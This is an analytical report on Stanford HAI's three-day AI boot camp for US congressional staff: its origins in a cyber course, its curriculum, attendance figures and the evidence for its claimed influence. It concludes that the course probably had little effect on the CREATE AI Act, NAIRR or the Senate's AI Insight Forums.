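# Stanford HAI's Congressional Boot Camp on AI: its claimed influence and its critics

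## What is the boot camp, and who attends it?

The Congressional Boot Camp on AI is a three-day course for US congressional staff. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) runs it on campus in California each August. Stanford founded the institute in 2019, and its stated mission is to advance AI "research, education, policy and practice to improve the human ..." (Stanford HAI, 2023). About two dozen House and Senate staff attend each year. Most of the teachers are Stanford professors, and the others include company executives and people from civil society groups. The latest course ran from 10 to 12 August 2026.

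The students are all staffers, the paid employees who advise members and committees of Congress, draft bills and negotiate the wording with other offices. Members vote on more subjects than anyone could master, so on a technical matter the staffer who covers it often decides which experts the office hears and what goes into the first draft. One example is Will Burns, whose biography appears in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the booklet for that year's course. He handles AI for Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House's Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Task Force. Burns helped draft and negotiate the task force's final report, and he now works on bills for a national AI framework, including the question of whether federal law should override state law.

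HAI argues that such people cannot keep up with the field unaided. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, then the institute's directors, pointed out in their welcome letter to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the top AI conferences publish more than 71,000 papers a year. The difficulty is real, but a course leads to a new law only if a staffer learns something she would not have picked up anyway and uses it to persuade a member, and Congress then passes the result.

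Three federal initiatives matter for judging whether that has happened. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers shared computing power, data and tools. Li served in 2021–22 on the NAIRR Task Force, the federal advisory group that designed it. The CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would establish NAIRR permanently in law. The AI Insight Forums were nine closed sessions in autumn 2023 at which senators heard invited experts on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was still planning the forums when that year's boot camp met. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) presented the course as a head start for staff.

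### From cybersecurity to AI

The format is older than HAI. In August 2014, two dozen senior House and Senate staffers came to Stanford for a three-day Congressional Cyber Boot Camp organised by Amy Zegart and Herbert Lin (Hoover Institution, 2014). Hoover, a policy research centre at Stanford, sponsored it jointly with the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The staffers listened to academics and executives, played officials in a simulated cyber crisis and visited Google. The camp was meant to give them knowledge and contacts that would help them write better cybersecurity legislation, according to CISAC's *Inaugural cyber boot camp brings congressional staffers to Silicon Valley*. In its 2022 booklet, HAI names Russell Wald, now the institute's executive director, as a third founder.

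Stanford repeated the cyber course in 2015 and 2017. Bolkan (2017) reported in *Stanford Hosts Cyber Bootcamp for Congressional Staffers* that it by then covered topics from car security to the psychology and economics of cybersecurity, and that Zegart was calling it "our signature event". Today's AI course descends from it, and its stated aims are worded almost identically. In Hoover Institution's *Congressional Cyber Boot Camp 2015* (2015), the organisers hoped to give staffers a "conceptual framework" so that they could "anticipate the problems of tomorrow". Stanford HAI (2024) hoped that participants would leave with a "conceptual framework" and "better anticipate the challenges of tomorrow".

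The 2019 boot camp covered cybersecurity as well as AI. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Senior Congressional Staff Visit Stanford* (2019) describes a "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Boot Camp" that Lin led with the center's Andrew Grotto. Hoover, the Cyber Policy Center and HAI, then in its first year, co-sponsored it. Much of the programme concerned security. Staffers had to decide whether a fictional hospital should pay a ransom to hackers, heard about current threats from the head of the security company FireEye, and tried breaking into webcams. The AI part consisted of a session on machine learning, a talk by Li, a visit to Stanford's self-driving car researchers and the keynote dinner.

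HAI launched its own course in August 2022. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes it as the first Stanford congressional boot camp "focused solely on AI".

This history explains why sources number the camps differently. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff and their travel, counts 2022 as the first year and 2024 as the third. *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's web page for the course, includes a video from the 2025 camp with the phrase "now in its fifth year", which is correct only if 2019 counts (2019, 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025). But HAI also called the 2022 course "inaugural" at the time. For judging any effect on AI policy, 2022 is the better starting point, because the 2019 course belonged largely to other parts of Stanford and AI was only part of it.

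### Who can apply, and why they go to California

Applications for the 2026 course were due to open in April. HAI wants mid-level and senior staff with an interest in technology policy. It turns away congressional fellows, who work on Capitol Hill for a limited term, because it designed the course for permanent staff. The course has no online version. Stanford pays for flights, hotel, local transport and course meals, so House staffers need approval from the House Committee on Ethics, which must receive its *Primary Trip Sponsor Form* at least 30 days before departure. Staff who finish the course receive a Stanford certificate.

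Demand seems healthy. The old cyber course had a waiting list, according to CISAC's *Exploring cybersecurity, Capitol Hill-style*. Wald said in 2023 that applications for the AI course had risen by 40 per cent that year, though HAI did not publish the number of applications.

Zegart explained the location in 2014 by saying that Stanford sits at "ground zero for the tech revolution", 3,000 miles from Washington. HAI's welcome letters still emphasize Silicon Valley, and on campus attendees can visit laboratories and easily meet people who build the technology. But a university can also teach Congress in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes a Johns Hopkins event there in July 2024 for about 50 staffers, roughly twice the size of a Stanford class. The distance gives Stanford three uninterrupted days with attendees, in a month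 when Congress is usually in recess.

### What the course covers

The days are long. According to the timetable attached to Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), the staffers that year took a 7 a.m. flight from Washington, began class just after 11 a.m. California time and caught the bus to their hotel at 7.30 p.m.

The August 2026 agenda has fifteen classroom sessions over the three days, nearly all an hour long, plus two site visits and three evening talks. Typically two or three experts speak and a moderator runs the discussion.

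Monday was devoted to the basics, starting with the case for "human-centered" AI, which means involving users, affected communities and other disciplines early in a system's design. Later sessions covered the data that AI systems learn from, computing power and chips, risk, and how governments regulate AI. HAI's description of the risk session focuses on safety-critical machines, such as driverless cars and autonomous aircraft, and on problems such as biased inputs and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. At dinner, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about automation and work.

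Tuesday's sessions were mostly about AI in health care, robotics (with a tour of Stanford's robotics centre), schools and government agencies. They were followed by a panel on the role of business and then a keynote dinner, where Li appeared on stage with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state who directs Hoover.

Wednesday began at SLAC, a national physics laboratory at Stanford. The rest of the day covered AI's use in science, its demand for electricity, national security, the law, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The longest classroom session, on national security, lasted ninety minutes. HAI staff briefly reviewed earlier material and took questions over breakfast on the second and third days.

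About half of these subjects, including chips, energy, robotics and agents, are new since 2022. Data, risk, health, education, government use, business and security have been there from the start. The first AI-only course also had sessions on disinformation and deepfakes, climate, the arts, addiction to digital media and competition with China, none of which has its own session in the 2026 agenda. The focus has shifted from AI's effects on culture and public debate towards the machinery and industry behind it. The debate in Washington has shifted in roughly the same way.

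HAI appears to have dropped a crisis simulation from the boot camp. The syllabus that Stanford HAI (2023) filed with the House included a three-hour exercise in which staffers acted as the National Security Council during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and had to consider deploying AI. The 2025 course description also listed such a simulation, but neither that year's final timetable nor the 2026 agenda includes one. Without it, the course consists of panels, talks and tours, and gives staffers less practice at making decisions than the cyber boot camps did.

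### How many have attended

No single source has complete figures, and where sources overlap, their figures differ slightly. The table compares them. The party columns show the party of the member or committee side a staffer works for, which may differ from the staffer's own politics.

| Year | Stanford HAI's figures and lists | LegiStorm's count | Democratic | Republican | No party given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
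| 2019 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 25 reported; 26 biographies in the booklet | 24 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 2023 | 28 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 2024 | – | 27 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 2025 | 15 names, House only | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026 | 24 biographies in the booklet | – | 11 | 10 | 3 |

Almost certainly 24 people attended the 2022 boot camp. HAI printed 26 biographies beforehand and reported 25 participants in an article two days after the course ended. A year later, it gave a running total of 76 participants since 2019. Subtracting 24 for 2019 and 28 for 2023 leaves 24 for 2022 and none for 2020 or 2021. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* also lists 24 travellers, each with a disclosure form and a cost. A couple of people probably dropped out.

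Dropouts may also explain why HAI counted 28 people in 2023 and LegiStorm counted 32. LegiStorm used the participant lists in the travel disclosures, and Stanford seems to prepare such lists well in advance. The file name of the 2025 House list begins with the digits for 1 July, six weeks before the trip. HAI's 28 is therefore the safer figure, and LegiStorm's 27 for 2024 could be slightly high for the same reason.

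The 2025 filing covers only the House. If the Senate sent about ten people that year, as it was due to in 2026, the class had about 25 people. The 2026 booklet has biographies of 14 House and 10 Senate staffers, but HAI prepared it before the event, so a few of them may not have attended.

Together, these figures suggest that about 130 staffers have taken the AI-only course since 2022, or a little over 150 if the 2019 class is included. Congress employs well over 10,000 people in its members' offices and committees, so even the larger number is below 2 per cent of that workforce, and some of those staffers have since left. Many congressional employees answer constituents' letters or manage schedules, though, so the share among staff who work on technology must be much higher.

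HAI describes the course as bipartisan, and attendance supports that description. In the four years with figures for both chambers, 52 participants came from the Democratic side and 50 from the Republican. Neither party has led by more than two participants in any year.

Only 11 of the 24 staffer biographies for the 2026 class mention artificial intelligence. The other 13 staffers include people who cover energy, health and defence, as well as the House Appropriations Committee's director of member services. That mix could be a strength, since bills on all those subjects now involve AI, but it also means many participants have little direct say over bills about AI itself.

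Some influential offices have sent staff repeatedly. Obernolte's legislative director was on the list in 2022, four years before Burns. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology had two staffers on the 2022 list and three on the 2025 list. The 2024 class included staff of the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, and Jeffries's office had another staffer on the 2025 list.

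## What do HAI and former participants say it changed?

HAI and its former participants mostly say that staffers learned from the boot camp and met useful people there. HAI also points to the course's popularity and to alumni who later took senior jobs. It does not credit the boot camp with any particular bill in its articles, annual report or course booklet from 2023 to 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from HAI or from people it chose to quote.

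### Demand and satisfaction

HAI's main figure is a 40 per cent rise in applications in 2023. Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported that "hundreds" of people applied for that year's 28 places, according to a newsletter item reposted in *UAE taps new help to gin up good press* (2023). If that means at least 200, HAI accepted no more than one applicant in seven.

Daniel Zhang, then HAI's senior manager for policy initiatives, linked the growing interest to AI's move "from fringe technology to mainstream". That is probably right, but it means the application figure reflects how much staffers wanted to learn about AI, not how much they learned at Stanford, since people apply before taking the course.

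When an office sends aides more than once, that is slightly better evidence that it finds the boot camp useful. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had an aide at the 2023 boot camp and another in the 2026 class. House members must authorise these trips in advance, and an office that thought the first a waste of time would be less likely to approve a second. But Stanford pays for the trips, so an office might approve one without expecting much from it.

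Agbeko Petty, a Democratic counsel on the House Judiciary Committee who attended in 2023, told Stanford HAI that every congressional staffer should take the opportunity. Herbert Lin, who helped run the 2019 course, called it "the best boot camp ever".

### What staffers learned

Petty also gave the clearest statement by a named participant about learning from the course: "I left with a more nuanced understanding of AI's potential and risks". Petty mentioned the importance of governance too, including fairness, accountability and transparency. The claim is easy to believe, since most people would learn as much from three days with specialists, but Petty did not describe a particular fact learned or opinion changed. HAI published the remark eight days after the course ended, too early to know whether the knowledge would affect any work in Congress.

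An unnamed staffer at the 2019 course was more specific. In that year's ransomware exercise, the staffer played a member of a fictional hospital's IT team. The staffer told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that paying the ransom was unthinkable "as a policy person", but that someone in the hospital's position had to favour it. The staffer called dropping the policy role "the biggest takeaway". This account links a change of perspective to a specific exercise, but it concerns cybersecurity, and the AI course seems to have since dropped that type of exercise.

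HAI's claims about what participants learn have become firmer over time. In the 2023 syllabus, HAI wrote "We hope" that participants will leave with the "conceptual framework" they need. In its 2025 annual report, it presented this as a result, writing that it had trained 25 congressional staffers that year, "giving participants a conceptual framework". HAI cited no test or survey to justify the change.

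Russell Wald told VentureBeat, a technology news site, about a target from the time of the first cyber course. Someone on the Intelligence Committee had said to one of his colleagues that raising Congress's general knowledge from three to five on a ten-point scale would do the nation a service. HAI could measure progress toward such a target by asking participants to rate themselves before and after the course. But a good introduction to AI might convince some staffers that they know less than they thought, so their ratings could fall even though they had learned something.

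Official travel records add almost nothing, because the forms exist to reveal who paid for a trip and whether it was proper. Each House traveller must file a disclosure within 15 days of returning. The form published by the Clerk of the House (2023) has a space for "Meetings and Events Attended" but none for lessons learned. In 2022 one traveller wrote "agenda attached" in that space, according to a form released by the Clerk of the House.

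The course's privacy rules may also limit what outsiders hear. In 2023 HAI held most sessions under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It admitted some media, but only to the business panel and the keynote dinner. Staffers could still describe what they had learned, though HAI asked those who wanted to speak to reporters about the course to contact the organisers. Under this arrangement, outsiders tend to hear more from satisfied participants than from dissatisfied ones.

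### Contacts

In *Empowering Policymakers* (2025), Stanford HAI wrote that boot camp participants have "the opportunity to make new connections" with colleagues from the other party. HAI gave no example of two staffers who met there and later worked on something together, though such cases may well exist.

In the same article, Mykel Kochenderfer, an AI safety researcher who has long taught at the boot camp, argued that "the value flows in both directions", with staffers learning the technical concepts and professors coming to understand the government's problems and priorities. HAI added that participants' questions across its education programmes had given faculty new perspectives for their research, but again did not identify a project that changed as a result. Kochenderfer's claim is still among the more credible ones because he was describing his own teaching experience.

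The organisers of the old cyber course made bolder claims about the contacts it led to. Lin told CISAC in 2017 that alumni routinely called him for advice on cyber policy or legislation. Amy Zegart said that after a lawyer for Senator John McCain took the course, McCain, then chair of the Armed Services Committee, visited Stanford and consulted its experts over several years. Lin also believed that the course had helped him win a place on President Obama's commission on cybersecurity.

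These stories suggest that a boot camp could affect policy even if participants forgot the lectures, because they would know which Stanford experts to call for advice later. But the stories come from the organisers, and Lin and Zegart said that many of the conversations were confidential, so outsiders cannot check what the advice was or whether anyone followed it. The stories also concern a different course, and HAI has published no comparable account of an AI boot camp participant calling a professor about a bill.

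### Later careers

In August 2023, Wald told HAI's news writer that one person from the first year had joined President Biden's cabinet. He said others had leading positions at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets technical standards, and at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. HAI did not name these people or say how many there were.

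Wald told VentureBeat that the cabinet member had worked for the House Ways and Means Committee and was now the US Trade Representative. VentureBeat took this to mean Katherine Tai, which is almost certainly right. Tai held the post from March 2021 to January 2025, according to *What Would a Rational and Effective U.S.-China Trade Policy Look Like?* (2026), a Harvard Law School notice for a talk she gave.

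Travel records are consistent with her attendance but do not prove it. Capital News Service's *Congressional Travel Explorer*, a database of sponsored trips, lists one by Tai that began on 26 August 2019, without a destination or sponsor. According to Capital News Service, another House staffer left that day on a four-day trip to Stanford that the university paid for. Tai's trip lasted seven days, so if she went to the boot camp, she did not go straight home afterward.

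Even if Tai did attend, a three-day course on cybersecurity and AI cannot explain much of her rise. When Biden chose her to run the trade representative's office, she had already worked there from 2007 to 2014, litigating disputes before the World Trade Organization, and had been Ways and Means' chief trade counsel since 2017, according to Ballotpedia's *Katherine Tai*.

The same problem applies to the unnamed officials at NIST and the White House. HAI recruits mid-level and senior staff, and Stanford told the House in a sponsor form released by the Clerk of the House (2025) that every House invitee already had "jurisdictional oversight on artificial intelligence". These staffers are good candidates for promotion and for government technology jobs whether or not they attend the boot camp. Movement between Congress and the executive branch is also common. At least five of the 24 staffers in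 the 2026 booklet had worked in the executive branch before attending.

HAI's list of successes is also hard to interpret without knowing how many alumni did not reach senior posts and how many unsuccessful applicants did. Alumni careers could still matter, because a promoted staffer can apply the course's lessons to bigger decisions. Showing this would require an example of a decision that the lessons changed, and HAI has not offered one.

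### Legislation

The strongest claim about legislation is again about the cyber course. Zegart said in a 2015 talk that the course had "already paid dividends in legislation", according to the description of the Hoover Institution's *Decoding Cyber Threats* (2015). The description does not identify the legislation.

HAI is more careful in its claims about the AI course. Wald told VentureBeat that the aim was to help staffers think critically, not to "tell them what to do", and Stanford described the purpose to the House in the same way. A course with that aim could succeed without leading to any bill that HAI would credit to it.

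HAI does claim that some of its other work has affected legislation. The table compares how HAI describes five activities in its 2025 annual report.

| Activity | What HAI reports |
|---|---|
| Congressional boot camp | 25 staffers received training and a "conceptual framework" |
| Summer fellowships for students | One fellow drafted bills for Senator Todd Young; fellows "have advanced legislation" |
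| Research for California's report on frontier AI | The report informed debates that led to a state AI law, SB-53 |
| Online generative AI course for business leaders | More than 1,200 people enrolled and gave an average rating of 8 out of 10 |
| Workshop for non-profit and education workers | 32 people attended; three praised it by name |

Alberto Tono, the student who worked for Young, an Indiana Republican, was one of eight students HAI placed in Washington that summer. HAI does not name the bills he worked on or say whether Young introduced them. A fellow drafts text inside a senator's office, so HAI can easily trace the work to him. Tracing a bill to a three-day course would be much harder, since the staffer who wrote it would also have heard from colleagues, lobbyists, agencies and other academics.

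That explains only part of the difference in wording. HAI's claim about SB-53 is also loose, since HAI says only that the California report was a "reference point" for debates that "ultimately led" to the law. HAI could have made a similar claim for the boot camp if it had a plausible example. Its silence is weak evidence that it knows of no bill the course strongly influenced, though it might have kept quiet for other reasons, such as to protect staffers or to avoid looking like a lobbyist.

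In its 2025 report, HAI gave an average rating for its online business course and testimonials from named people for its non-profit workshop. It gave neither for the boot camp, although it had published Petty's praise in 2023. HAI may collect feedback from congressional staff and keep it private.

### What a fair test would look like

No before-and-after test, follow-up survey or outside evaluation of the boot camp appears in HAI's published accounts, its 2023 and 2026 agendas or the House travel filings. The breakfast reviews help with teaching but do not measure what staffers learned.

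HAI turns away so many applicants that it could run a good test of the course's effect. It could pick out all the applicants it would be happy to teach, then allocate at least some places by lottery. Wald wants a balance of parties and chambers, so HAI could hold a separate draw for each group, such as House Republicans. Because chance alone would decide who won a place in each draw, any later difference between winners and losers that was too big to be luck would be an effect of the course.

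Both groups would take a short test before August, another in September and a third a year later. The questions should resemble staffers' work. For example, staffers could read a draft definition of "AI system" and work out which products it covers, and markers who do not know who went to Stanford could grade the answers. The last round could also cover which experts staffers had consulted, whether they had worked with the other party on AI, and what bill text they had written or changed.

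If HAI disliked lotteries, it could compare the people it accepted with similar people it rejected, matching them by seniority, party, committee and previous work on AI. Previous work matters a great deal. When they arrived in 2026, Joel Burke already led on AI for Senator Mike Rounds, and Sydney Hess had supported Senator Mark Kelly's work on AI, including the release of his "AI for America" road map. If either helps to write an AI law in 2027, simply listing it as an alumni achievement would wrongly give the boot camp all the credit. Matching would reduce this problem but not remove it, because HAI may choose people for qualities that a form does not record, such as enthusiasm.

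The biggest difficulty in measuring the course's effect is the small number of staffers who attend. With 25 in each group, a standard statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average attendee above roughly 79 per cent of the comparison group. A knowledge test soon after the course might show a gap that large. Pooling four years of classes would lower the detectable effect to about 0.4 standard deviations.

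Effects on legislation would be harder to detect. If 20 per cent of the comparison group helped draft an AI bill within a year, about 38 per cent of attendees would have to do so for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference, even with 100 people in each group.

Rejected applicants can also learn about AI elsewhere. Besides the Johns Hopkins event in Washington, Bloomberg Law reported that Princeton held sessions for congressional and agency staff in May and June 2024. A comparison would therefore measure what Stanford adds to the other training available, which is more useful to know. Participants can also pass on what they learned to rejected applicants. Zach Vega of the Senate Republican Policy Committee, who was in the 2026 class, publishes weekly updates for other Senate staff. If he shares what he learned there and rejected applicants read it, the study would underestimate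 the course's effect.

A researcher could start much more cheaply by contacting the 2026 class in August 2027 and asking each person to name one piece of work the course had changed and explain how. Some would exaggerate out of politeness, but the researcher could check specific answers against drafts and ask colleagues whether they remembered events the same way.

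## Did it shape the CREATE AI Act, NAIRR or the Senate's AI Insight Forums?

The boot camp probably had little influence on the CREATE AI Act, NAIRR or the Insight Forums. HAI did influence NAIRR, and therefore the CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law. But it did most of that work before its first AI-only boot camp in August 2022, and it had more direct ways of reaching the bill's sponsors. Some of the sponsors' aides attended the boot camp, so a small indirect effect is possible.

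### The order of events

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | HAI's directors, with leaders of more than 20 universities, call for a "national research cloud" |
| June 2020 | Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman introduce a bill for a task force to design one |
| January 2021 | Congress creates the NAIRR Task Force through the annual defence law |
| October 2021 | HAI publishes a white paper with a blueprint for NAIRR |
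| May 2022 | The task force publishes its interim report |
| August 2022 | HAI holds its first AI-only boot camp |
| January 2023 | The task force publishes its final report |
| July 2023 | Members of both chambers introduce the first CREATE AI Act |
| August 2023 | HAI holds its second AI-only boot camp |
| September–December 2023 | Senators hold the AI Insight Forums |
| January 2024 | The National Science Foundation (NSF) launches a NAIRR pilot |
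| May 2024 | The senators who ran the forums publish an AI roadmap |
| July and September 2024 | A Senate committee and then a House committee approve the bill |
| March 2025 | House members reintroduce the bill |
| April 2026 | Senators reintroduce it |
| June 2026 | The House Science Committee approves it again |
| September 2026 | NSF sets up a long-term operations centre for NAIRR |

In 2020, HAI proposed that the government give academics shared access to computing power and data, because large companies could afford enough of both to train advanced AI systems and most universities could not. By the time the first AI-only class arrived at Stanford, Congress had ordered a design for such a resource and the task force had published a preliminary one, so that course cannot have led to any of this. The 2019 boot camp came seven months before HAI's proposal, but most of it concerned cybersecurity.

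The bill's supporters give HAI some credit for the idea. Senator Martin Heinrich's office wrote in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access* (2026) that HAI's work "significantly advanced the concept", but traced the recommendation to the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress and the president. The report came out in March 2021, two months after Congress created the task force, though the commission had urged something similar in 2020. HAI was therefore an early and effective advocate, but not the only one.

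The bill's content suggests that the task force was its main source. In its final report, the task force gave NAIRR four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve research capacity and advance trustworthy AI. The sponsors list almost the same goals for the CREATE AI Act, with more emphasis on testing and evaluating AI systems. The final report came out after the 2022 boot camp, but the task force had already been at work for more than a year when the boot camp was held.

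The 2022 boot camp was the only one devoted solely to AI that could have affected the CREATE AI Act's first introduction. The 2023 boot camp began on 7 August, after the sponsors had introduced the bill.

### Where NAIRR and the bill stand now

NAIRR exists as a pilot, but Congress has not made it permanent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the pilot, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. NSF could therefore start it without waiting for the CREATE AI Act.

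The pilot used resources from the government and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that NAIRR was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NSF says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024 and has over 25 private-sector partners.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to establish and run NAIRR's operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). The Texas Advanced Computing Center is its main partner. The centre will run NAIRR's website, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train users. Stanford, whose institute campaigned for NAIRR, is not one of the two institutions in charge.

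NAIRR's funding is much less than the roughly $2.6 billion the task force estimated it would need over its first six years. The operations centre's budget is not directly comparable, because the centre mostly coordinates resources that others provide. But Heinrich's office reports that he included only $30 million for NAIRR in the Senate's science spending bill for 2025, and MeriTalk reported that the House version of the CREATE AI Act would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new appropriations.

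The first CREATE AI Act bill got through committee in both chambers. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee advanced it in September 2024 along with eight other AI bills. Neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended in January 2025, so its supporters had to reintroduce it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House on 26 March 2025. The Senate version followed on 29 April 2026, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the original four sponsors plus Jon Husted and Chuck Schumer. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the House version by 29 votes to none. In early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB2385* (2025), still listed that vote as the last action. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

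Passing the CREATE AI Act would still matter, because a future administration would find it harder to end a programme that Congress had required by law than one that exists mainly because NSF chooses to run it.

### Did the sponsors' aides attend?

Four of the eight members who first sponsored the bill in 2023 had an aide on the 2022 boot camp list. The table compares that list with the offices HAI briefed in Washington during the 2021–22 academic year, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022).

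| Original sponsor | Did HAI list a briefing for the office? | Aide on the 2022 boot camp list |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D) | Yes | Military aide, covering defence and foreign policy |
| Sen. Cory Booker (D) | Yes | Lead aide on technology and telecoms |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R) | Yes | None |
| Sen. Todd Young (R) | No | None |
| Rep. Anna Eshoo (D) | Yes | None |
| Rep. Michael McCaul (R) | No | Legislative director, whose work included technology |
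| Rep. Jay Obernolte (R) | Yes | Legislative director with long experience of technology policy |
| Rep. Don Beyer (D) | No | None |

Even allowing for likely dropouts, at least two of the four aides must have gone, and most likely three or all four did.

The overlap is too large to be a coincidence. Of the 26 people on the 2022 list, 13 worked for individual members, and four of those members became original sponsors. A random selection of 13 of the 535 members of Congress would include about 0.2 future sponsors on average.

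But HAI did not pick attendees at random, and members who care about AI are more likely both to send staff to such a course and to sponsor AI bills. Heinrich, for example, had co-founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019 and worked to establish the NAIRR task force well before his aide went to Stanford, so the course cannot have been the source of his interest in NAIRR.

A better test is whether the boot camp won the bill new supporters. Eleven other House members had aides on the 2022 list or the final 2024 list that Stanford HAI filed with the House, and were still in the House when Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the bill in 2025. This count leaves out the Speaker and the minority leader, who rarely co-sponsor bills. Only one of the eleven, Suzan DelBene of Washington, is among the current bill's 35 sponsors. That is 9 per cent of the group, compared with 8 per cent of the whole House.

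This comparison covers so few offices that it could easily miss a modest effect, and it leaves out the 2023 class. Ted Lieu, whose aide attended that year, sponsors the current bill, but HAI had already briefed his office by August 2022.

A list of alumni could easily mislead. The deputy chief of staff to Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, was on an early list for the 2024 boot camp but not on the final one. Mullin later sponsored the bill, so anyone using the early list might have counted him as a success for the course.

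Eshoo sent an aide to the 2024 boot camp, but the aide advised her on health policy and attended a year after Eshoo introduced the CREATE AI Act.

### Did the boot camp teach NAIRR?

No session title or description in the 2022, 2023 or 2024 programmes mentions NAIRR. In the 2022 booklet, Stanford HAI refers to it only in Russell Wald's biography, which lists the 2021 white paper among his publications.

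Staffers may well have heard about it anyway. Wald, Daniel Ho and Jennifer King, three of the white paper's four authors, all spoke at the 2022 boot camp, and so did Fei-Fei Li, who was then on the task force. One session covered the data that AI systems need, and another covered what it takes to build a foundation model, a large AI system that developers can adapt to many uses. A speaker might naturally have pointed out that few universities could afford to build one and brought up NAIRR as the solution.

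The link became closer in 2024, when HAI added a session on computing power and chips. The session's description includes "the strategic importance of compute in national competitiveness", which is close to an argument NAIRR's supporters often make. But by then the CREATE AI Act was a year old and had already passed a Senate committee.

The published programmes do not show what speakers said, and Stanford HAI (2023) applied a privacy rule to most of that year's sessions, which makes it harder to find out. But if HAI had meant to use the boot camp to campaign for NAIRR, it would probably have devoted at least one session to the subject.

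### HAI's more direct routes

HAI openly promoted NAIRR outside the boot camp. In its 2022 annual report, it listed "Promote National AI Research Resource" as a separate activity and described two events meant to educate policymakers and "combat false narratives on the NAIRR". It did not explain which narratives it considered false. At one event, Wald joined researchers from HAI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to discuss how NAIRR would affect national security. At the other, he spoke with Hodan Omaar of the think tank Center for Data Innovation and Austin Carson, founder of the non-profit SeedAI, about how to design and run NAIRR.

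SeedAI is also one of six organisations that Heinrich's office names as supporters of the 2026 Senate bill. Stanford is not among the six.

Stanford faculty also briefed the offices of five of the bill's eight original sponsors, as well as both AI caucuses and the two committees that would later handle the bill. HAI describes these meetings as covering Stanford's AI research in general, so NAIRR may not have come up in all of them. But a briefing for one office lets a professor answer that office's questions and ask for its support, which is harder in front of a class of 24.

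HAI also knew some of these people well. Eshoo represented the district that includes Stanford, and she visited the university in the same academic year. Tina Huang, who ran HAI's policy programmes, had been an AI policy fellow for Representative Jerry McNerney, a co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus.

Li's place on the task force was probably the most valuable route to influence. She was one of only twelve members, and the group's job was to decide what NAIRR should look like. She could argue for particular features and see them go into a report that Congress had requested, whether or not any staffers came to Stanford.

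HAI also has links to the Trump administration's policy. Michael Kratsios, then an HAI policy fellow, was on the business panel at the 2024 boot camp. He later became the president's science adviser and helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which supports NAIRR. But Kratsios had already been the government's chief technology officer, and he taught at the boot camp, so his later role is no evidence that the course changed a staffer's mind.

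### The AI Insight Forums

The link between the boot camp and the forums is weaker still. Schumer announced the forums in June 2023, that year's boot camp ended on 9 August, and the first forum took place on 13 September. Journalists who wrote about the course that summer mentioned the coming forums, but this reflects the timing and isn't evidence of influence. The course might have helped some aides prepare their senators, but it cannot have been the reason for holding the forums.

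Schumer ran the forums with Heinrich, Rounds and Young. Of the four, only Heinrich had an aide on the 2022 boot camp list, and that aide worked on defence.

The forums included at least one Stanford teacher, Andrew Ng, who spoke at the one on AI risk in December 2023. Ng is an adjunct professor of computer science but is better known for founding AI and online education companies. He was not a speaker at the 2022, 2023 or 2024 boot camp, and senators had plenty of reasons unrelated to HAI to invite him.

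In May 2024 the four senators published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended that Congress pass the CREATE AI Act to authorise NAIRR, and that it fund the programme. This put the bill on the Senate leadership's list of priorities for AI. The endorsement is easy to explain without the boot camp, because three of the four senators had sponsored the bill before the first forum met. Schumer, the fourth, is now a sponsor too.

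### Could it have helped indirectly?

The best argument that the boot camp had an effect is that it gave an existing proposal a better-informed audience. A staffer who has spent an hour learning how much computing power AI needs may find NAIRR easier to understand, and may be quicker to recommend it when a sponsor's office calls. Syllabuses and press releases would not show this kind of influence.

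If the boot camp shaped the CREATE AI Act, the committees that handle the bill are a good place to look for evidence. Besides the two House Science staffers, the 2022 list included one from Senate Commerce, who advised its senior Republican on technology. But House Science approved ten bills at its June 2026 meeting, nearly all of them about AI, and none drew more than one vote against. The CREATE AI Act's unanimous vote was therefore normal for that committee, and the staff who had attended are unlikely to have made the difference.

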